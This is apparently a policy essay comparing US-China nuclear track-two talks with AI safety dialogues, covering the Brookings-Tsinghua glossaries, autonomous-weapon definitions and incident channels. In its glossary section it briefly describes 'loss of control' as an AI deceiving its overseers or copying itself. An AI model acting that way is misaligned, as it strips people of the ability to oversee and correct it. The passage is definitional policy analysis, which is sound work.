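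Some of what Kulacki found would worry an American planner even if it were translated perfectly. The textbook allows China to announce targets and visibly prepare missiles for launch to stop a *conventional* attack. This is consistent with China's no-first-use pledge, which doesn't rule out threats. But an American president who saw the preparations would have to decide whether to believe the pledge, possibly within hours.

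China's arsenal has also grown greatly since Kulacki's *Nuclear Quacks and Clucks* (2011) gave UCS's estimate that China had made between 200 and 300 warheads. In *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (2026), Peach puts the current arsenal at about 600 warheads and expects it to reach 1,000 by 2030. At the unofficial talks in July 2025 that Peach describes, Chinese participants said people in China now considered the existing arsenal too small even for minimum deterrence.

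China's nuclear force can no longer safely be called "small", and a 2004 textbook is a poor guide to its present plans. The growth also makes China's no-first-use pledge harder to check from outside. A few hundred warheads stored apart from their missiles would have been a poor force for striking first, so Americans had some reason to believe the pledge even if they distrusted the people making it. The growth does not show that the pledge was false, because a country that intends only to retaliate may want more warheads if it expects to lose many in a first strike or to face better missile defences.

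The best evidence of how dialogue affected American opinion comes from the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues, which Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general who took part, assessed in Roberts's *Taking Stock* (2020). After several rounds, she wrote, the American team stopped challenging the authenticity of China's no-first-use policy but still doubted that it would be credible in extreme circumstances. The Chinese participants came to see that the United States could refuse to promise no first use without having a policy of striking first.

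Yao's account of what the Americans thought calls for some caution, because she was a Chinese participant and considered the dialogues a success. But Brad Roberts, an American participant and former Pentagon official, also recalled that participants in the early meetings spent a lot of time defining terms and explaining each country's policy. If Yao is right, the talks cleared up the misunderstanding without resolving the disagreement. The Americans no longer thought that their counterparts were hiding the real policy, but they still could not know what China's leaders would do if they were about to lose a war.

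### Two glossaries for AI

Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue started on definitions much sooner than the nuclear scientists had. They soon saw the lack of shared definitions as an obstacle to understanding each other's views, according to Brookings (2025). When they compared their first six terms in Munich in February 2024, they set out the definitions that each government's agencies had published, without seeking a compromise text, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

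The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published their results in August 2024 as two parallel glossaries, one by each team. In February 2025 they proposed 20 more terms related to AI risk, and each team defined nine of them, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). On 20 January 2026, Brookings added another term and Tsinghua published an entry on "loss of control".

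With parallel glossaries, neither side has to accept the other's definition, so a disagreement over a term like "limited deterrence" can't delay the work. But negotiators then have no agreed meaning to put in a treaty. The Chinese team included two professors from a military university and two retired senior colonels, which may reduce the risk that its vocabulary differs from the army's.

The entries on autonomous weapons differ in a way that could matter a great deal. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) uses the Pentagon's definition, a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated it. This includes weapons that an operator can override. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) follows a Chinese government paper that divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable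 ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five characteristics:

- It is lethal.
- It operates without any human control throughout its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns and changes in ways that humans can't predict.

China wants to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ban would not cover a weapon that chose its own targets but had an off switch, and few armies would want a weapon without one. An American who heard only that China favoured the ban might wrongly think it was sweeping.

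The Chinese entry for "meaningful human control" is stricter than the American one in that it requires a human to confirm critical steps, including the last one before a strike. The Chinese team notes that the phrase is not an official military term. The American team requires that operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have proper training and a well-tested weapon. A missile that picked its target an hour after launch might meet the American definition but probably not the Chinese one.

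The entries on "loss of control" overlap more. The American team means a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese literature had no established definition. The definition it offers also covers a system that fails to pursue the goals humans intended. But it lists the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons to terrorists as a form of lost control. Americans would normally call this misuse, since the AI system may be doing exactly what its user asks.

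English speakers don't always agree on what terms mean either. Brookings defines an existential risk as one that could permanently harm a fifth of the world's population, or make half of the world's infrastructure or liveable environment immediately unusable. Many Western AI researchers use the term for human extinction or something close to it.

### Safety and security

The most awkward word to translate is the "safety" in "AI safety", because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. English speakers usually use *safety* for accidents and systems that go wrong, and *security* for protection from hostile people. *Anquan* means "security" in the Chinese title of the 2008 nuclear glossary, and Tsinghua's entry on loss of control translates it as "safety" in some places and "security" in others.

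Because *anquan* can mean both "safety" and "security", Chinese readers can miss a change in English wording. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a literal Chinese translation of the name could stay the same. The essay in China Focus argues that in American policy "safety" suggests a danger that countries share, whereas "security" suggests an advantage over a rival. A Chinese official reading about *anquan* would have to work out from the context which one an American meant.

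The two sides also have different priorities, which a translator can do little about. In *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (Geopolitechs, 2026), a participant in track two talks describes being struck by "how differently the two sides understand 'AI safety.'" Chinese policymakers and people in industry mostly raised existing problems, such as American chip restrictions, rules for registering AI models, compliance with content rules, and copyright in training data. The Americans talked mainly about the most advanced models, catastrophic risks, and the possibility of humans losing control of AI agents. Some Chinese experts asked why the United States should lead the conversation when it had no federal law on AI. The Americans replied that California had its own rules and that existing consumer protection law applied to AI.

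This is one participant's impression, and it probably overstates the contrast. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China had begun to discuss catastrophic risks from advanced AI more concretely by 2025. The Chinese government framework that Tsinghua's entry quotes warns that AI might become self-aware, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Chinese experts have the words for these dangers, so the two sides seem to differ mostly on which problems deserve attention first.

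Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who works on the glossary, told China Daily that the aim was to understand "why we define things differently". In an article for Tsinghua CISS, Dong argued that governments and companies choose terms that suit them. Americans talk about existential risks from advanced models, which makes American companies seem both dangerous and indispensable. China calls AI safety a global public good, partly to say that a few countries should not monopolise the rules. The IDAIS scientists used the same phrase in Venice, though probably not all of them meant it as a criticism of Western dominance.

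### Disputes a glossary could settle

A glossary would now be most useful for the AI incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026. If a Chinese official reported a "loss of control", the Americans would need to know immediately whether a system had escaped its operators or terrorists had obtained instructions for a weapon. These emergencies require different responses, and officials could easily agree on separate terms for them in advance. They could also specify whether a meeting on AI *anquan* would cover accidents, attacks or both. In talks on autonomous weapons, a glossary would show negotiators that they had two different bans in mind, but they would still have to choose between them.

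Better translation would not help with chip controls. The Americans understand their Chinese counterparts' complaints but do not accept that the subject belongs in a discussion of AI safety.

Transparency would be just as hard. Unlike Brookings's glossary, Tsinghua's includes the condition that transparency must not harm national interests. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts fear that foreigners would use inspections of a model's code and training data to gather intelligence. Without inspections, though, promises would be difficult to verify. The nuclear experts had much the same argument. The Americans wanted to know more about China's arsenal, but the Chinese believed that uncertainty helped a small force survive.

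Many Chinese observers also doubt that an American commitment on AI would outlast a change of president or a hostile Congress. Yao's American colleagues had a similar doubt about no first use.

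## Influence on governments and political interruptions

Unofficial talks can influence a government in stages. Officials may hear what the participants learned, the government's advisers may then recommend something new, and the government may change its policy. A meeting with a vice minister shows only that the organisers have access to officials, although organisers often cite it as a sign of influence. The nuclear exchanges with China often had excellent access. Changes in advice are much harder to document, and nobody has been able to prove that the talks changed either government's policy.

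### The Beijing and Hawaii dialogues

The Beijing and Hawaii dialogues probably had the widest access of any channel. Participants met 22 times, half in each place. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million on the dialogues over 15 years, or roughly $230,000 a meeting. Roberts called them "essentially the only game in town", because the two governments rarely held official talks about nuclear weapons.

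The Beijing series began in April 2004 with 29 people, who presented papers and took questions. Attendance grew to more than 80 after 2009. Yao Yunzhu, the retired Chinese general, recalls in Roberts's volume that the Chinese team came to include generals, arms control ambassadors, weapons scientists and missile officers. The Americans brought senior officials from the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, along with retired four-star commanders, and their hosts took them to meet senior Chinese officers and diplomats. The Hawaii meetings included a larger share of academics and spent more time on concepts and imagined scenarios. Both series eventually covered AI, and participants considered whether a no-first-use pledge could apply to cyberspace.

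Yao thought the dialogues thrived after 2009 because the politics had changed. President Obama supported a world without nuclear weapons, and his administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy reduced their role. The review's attention to their concerns encouraged the Chinese participants. Roberts, a core participant in the dialogues, was the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear and missile defence policy from 2009 to 2013. Despite this access, Obama did not commit the United States to no first use, as Wang notes, and Washington has never adopted it.

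The Pentagon also hoped for official talks with the Chinese military, but the dialogues failed to bring these about. President Bush had proposed contact between the two countries' nuclear commanders in 2006, and the defence ministries held one seminar on nuclear issues in April 2008 but never held another. The unofficial meetings may even have made it easier for China to refuse, because it could hear American views and explain its own without committing to anything.

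### Claims about treaties

Participants in the CISAC exchange believed it had helped persuade China to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, and to drop its demand that the test ban allow "peaceful" nuclear explosions for purposes such as civil engineering. Wang says only that the dialogue "may also have helped convince the authorities" to sign the treaties, and warns that this cannot be proved while China's archives are closed. Historians cannot compare what Zhu Guangya's scientists advised before and after they met the Americans, or find out how much their leaders listened.

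China had other reasons to sign. It was isolated after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and wanted to repair its reputation. In 1991 France announced that it would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would leave China as the only recognised nuclear power outside it. The claim about peaceful explosions is the most plausible of the three, because it concerns a technical problem. It is very hard to verify that a "peaceful" explosion has taught its designers nothing about weapons, and a physicist could persuade another physicist of this more easily than a diplomat could.

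The claims for Pugwash have similar weaknesses. Gardels credited it with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, but according to Wang, historians generally think the treaty became possible because Kennedy and Khrushchev rethought the Cold War after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Scientists did help work out how to detect secret tests. Panofsky believed that the treaty's ban on tests in outer space rested "heavily" on negotiations in Geneva in 1959, but those were official talks, in which he led the American technical delegation. Pugwash's clearest connection to the treaty is Jerome Wiesner, who had attended its conferences before he became Kennedy's science adviser.

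The case for unofficial influence is stronger with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Paul Doty, a Harvard scientist, led informal discussions with Soviet scientists in the early 1970s. He also led a small group, including Panofsky, that advised Henry Kissinger during the treaty negotiations, so Americans who talked to Soviet scientists could also talk to the negotiator. But Doty's discussions took place under the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, not Pugwash. The members of his group had also all advised presidents before, so they might have given Kissinger the same advice without meeting any Soviet scientists.

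At Geneva, the Soviet scientists insisted that verification would be easier and more effective than the Americans believed, which was what the Soviet government wanted to hear. Panofsky concluded that the attempt to separate the science from the politics had essentially failed.

### The advice to test faster

Scientists who understand arms control do not necessarily advise restraint. In 1986 Chinese weapons scientists saw that a test ban might be coming and urged their leaders to speed up nuclear testing first, because China was behind in weapons design and a ban would have kept it there. President Eisenhower's science advisers had used the same reasoning in 1958, when they recommended a test ban that would freeze the American lead.

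The 1986 advice came two years before Panofsky's first meeting, so CISAC can't be blamed for it. But the exchange then gave the Chinese weapons institutes more information about American thinking on a ban. China went on testing until July 1996 and signed the treaty two months later. This sequence is equally consistent with the scientists helping China to accept the ban and with their using what they knew to finish their tests in time. Both could be true, since weapons designers who have completed their tests have less reason to oppose a ban.

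An AI company would have a similar incentive to train its next model sooner if its researchers learned at a dialogue that governments were likely to limit the training of powerful models.

### Five interruptions

| Date | Who acted | What stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | US National Academy of Sciences | CISAC's talks with Chinese scientists | The killings around Tiananmen Square |
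| 1998–99 | US government | The laboratory-to-laboratory programme | Allegations of technology theft in a congressional report, the Cox Report |
| 2008 | China | A second official seminar on nuclear issues | A US arms sale to Taiwan |
| 2018–20 | The Pentagon, after Chinese participation had declined | The Beijing and Hawaii dialogues | Falling Chinese participation and China's refusal to begin official talks |
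| 2024 | China | Official arms control talks | Arms sales to Taiwan and other US conduct |

China stopped official talks twice, citing Taiwan both times. The Americans ended or paused the three exchanges between experts, although the Chinese had already begun to withdraw from the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues. The Beijing series last met in 2017 and the Hawaii series in 2019. Roberts says the Pentagon ended its support that year, while Yao dates the formal end to March 2020.

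Most of these reasons had little to do with what the experts discussed. The Cox Report was different because it alleged the theft of technology, which made contact between the laboratories look dangerous in itself. Experts can wait for a general political dispute to pass, but an exchange is much harder to restart once politicians regard it as a way for secrets to leak.

The channels that survived depended less on the two governments. CISAC and its Chinese counterpart resumed their talks after 1989 and were still meeting in 2020. The Summer Symposium also kept meeting almost every year. Private funding probably helped both, since the Pentagon could not withdraw it. The Symposium was also less likely to be targeted because its students had few secrets to give away. This is an advantage of UCS's approach, but governments may not notice meetings that are minor enough to escape cancellation.

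### The Shanghai meeting of March 2024

Kulacki, who has often defended unofficial talks, described a possible counterexample to their supporters' usual assumption that whatever reaches the government will encourage it to cooperate.

In November 2023 American and Chinese diplomats held official arms control talks in Washington. The Americans wanted to learn more about China's nuclear plans, and one senior official complained that they had heard nothing new. Four months later, experts from the two countries met unofficially in Shanghai. Pacific Forum's David Santoro organised the American side. The Chinese team of 17 was led by Hu Side, the weapons designer who had reported to Zhu every night in 1988 and who still advised China's leaders.

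The meeting went badly, according to Kulacki's *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why* (2024). One Chinese participant, a veteran of these dialogues, told UCS that he had "lost heart" and that the chance to avoid an arms race had gone. He blamed the United States. Others were less pessimistic, but not encouraging. Kulacki reports that the Chinese experts' opinions were summarised for senior officials. China suspended the official talks in July, and Kulacki thinks it "highly likely" that those opinions played a part.

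This last step is Kulacki's inference. China's foreign ministry blamed arms sales to Taiwan and said that American behaviour had damaged the political atmosphere. Those grievances might have been enough to cause the suspension without any advice from Shanghai. The official meeting in November had also disappointed both sides. But the inference is about as strong as the claim that CISAC helped to bring China into the test ban. In both cases, well-placed scientists talked to Americans, their views could reach the leadership, and the government then acted in line with those views. If this is enough evidence to credit unofficial talks with China's joining the treaty, it is also reason to consider that they contributed to the suspension.

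The Chinese still seemed open to some dialogue. They brought a group of young scientists and analysts to Shanghai and insisted on a 90-minute session for them, despite initial American objections.

### Official talks on AI

The two governments first held official talks about AI in Geneva in May 2024, but their delegations were badly matched. The Americans sent technology specialists from the White House and the State Department to discuss the risks of advanced AI, while a foreign ministry official responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese side. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

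After the United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold new talks, the American side wanted to discuss how to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). At the New York trade talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Within a week, both governments announced the incident channel at the Washington summit.

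Trump and Xi also agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the AI safety channel, or what either side would have to disclose. Almost two months later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

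Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement he described goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But this account comes from one American official, and the exact wording matters a great deal because the two countries define human control differently.

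The Shenzhen meeting was a summit, not the round of AI talks that the governments had promised for November. By early December there was no public report of those talks. The governments may have held them quietly or missed the date.

### The case for track two's influence on AI policy

The unofficial track two talks certainly came first. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began almost five years before the Geneva talks, and its participants were comparing definitions of "meaningful human control" before either presidential agreement. The IDAIS scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials in March 2024. In April 2026 they warned about AI-enabled cyberattacks, which the Americans wanted to discuss in September.

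This shows access and a good choice of subjects, but it does not show that the scientists put those subjects on the official agenda. Both governments had already published positions on human control of weapons, and the Brookings and Tsinghua teams found many of their definitions there. The governments also had their own reasons to worry about cyberattacks, and Bessent has complained about attackers using "dangerous" Chinese AI models.

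Officials credit their leaders. Xinhua reported that the two sides had reached the September agreement during Xi's visit, and Bessent said that Trump had directed the new dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Officials would probably say this regardless of who had the idea first. Better evidence would be a negotiator's recollection of using a track two paper, or an unusual phrase that appeared in such a paper and later in an official text. A government briefing that recommended a proposal and named the dialogue it came from would be stronger still. Without such evidence, one can say only that track two may have made the official talks easier to begin.

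### Chips, distillation and sanctions

US controls on advanced chip exports are the most persistent source of friction. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Trump and Xi still met three days later. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed AI chips and export controls among the big issues that remained unresolved.

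In September the negotiators had kept chip controls out of the AI talks, which may be one reason the talks continued after the November restrictions. In nuclear arms control, by contrast, China twice suspended official talks over Taiwan. But two months is a short time to judge by, and excluding chip controls has a drawback, because many Chinese experts regard them as part of the subject.

In September 2026 American agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on a large scale. This accusation resembles the Cox Report more than the chip dispute does, because it also alleges that technology was taken. The Cox Report ended an entire laboratory programme, including its work on guarding nuclear material, so the new accusation could harm the AI dialogues too, even though distillation happens outside them.

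The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, helped host the March 2024 session of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). A year later the US government put the academy on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the organisations on it. The listing does not forbid scientists to meet there, but a university lawyer might advise against it, particularly if the scientists planned to discuss unpublished technical work.
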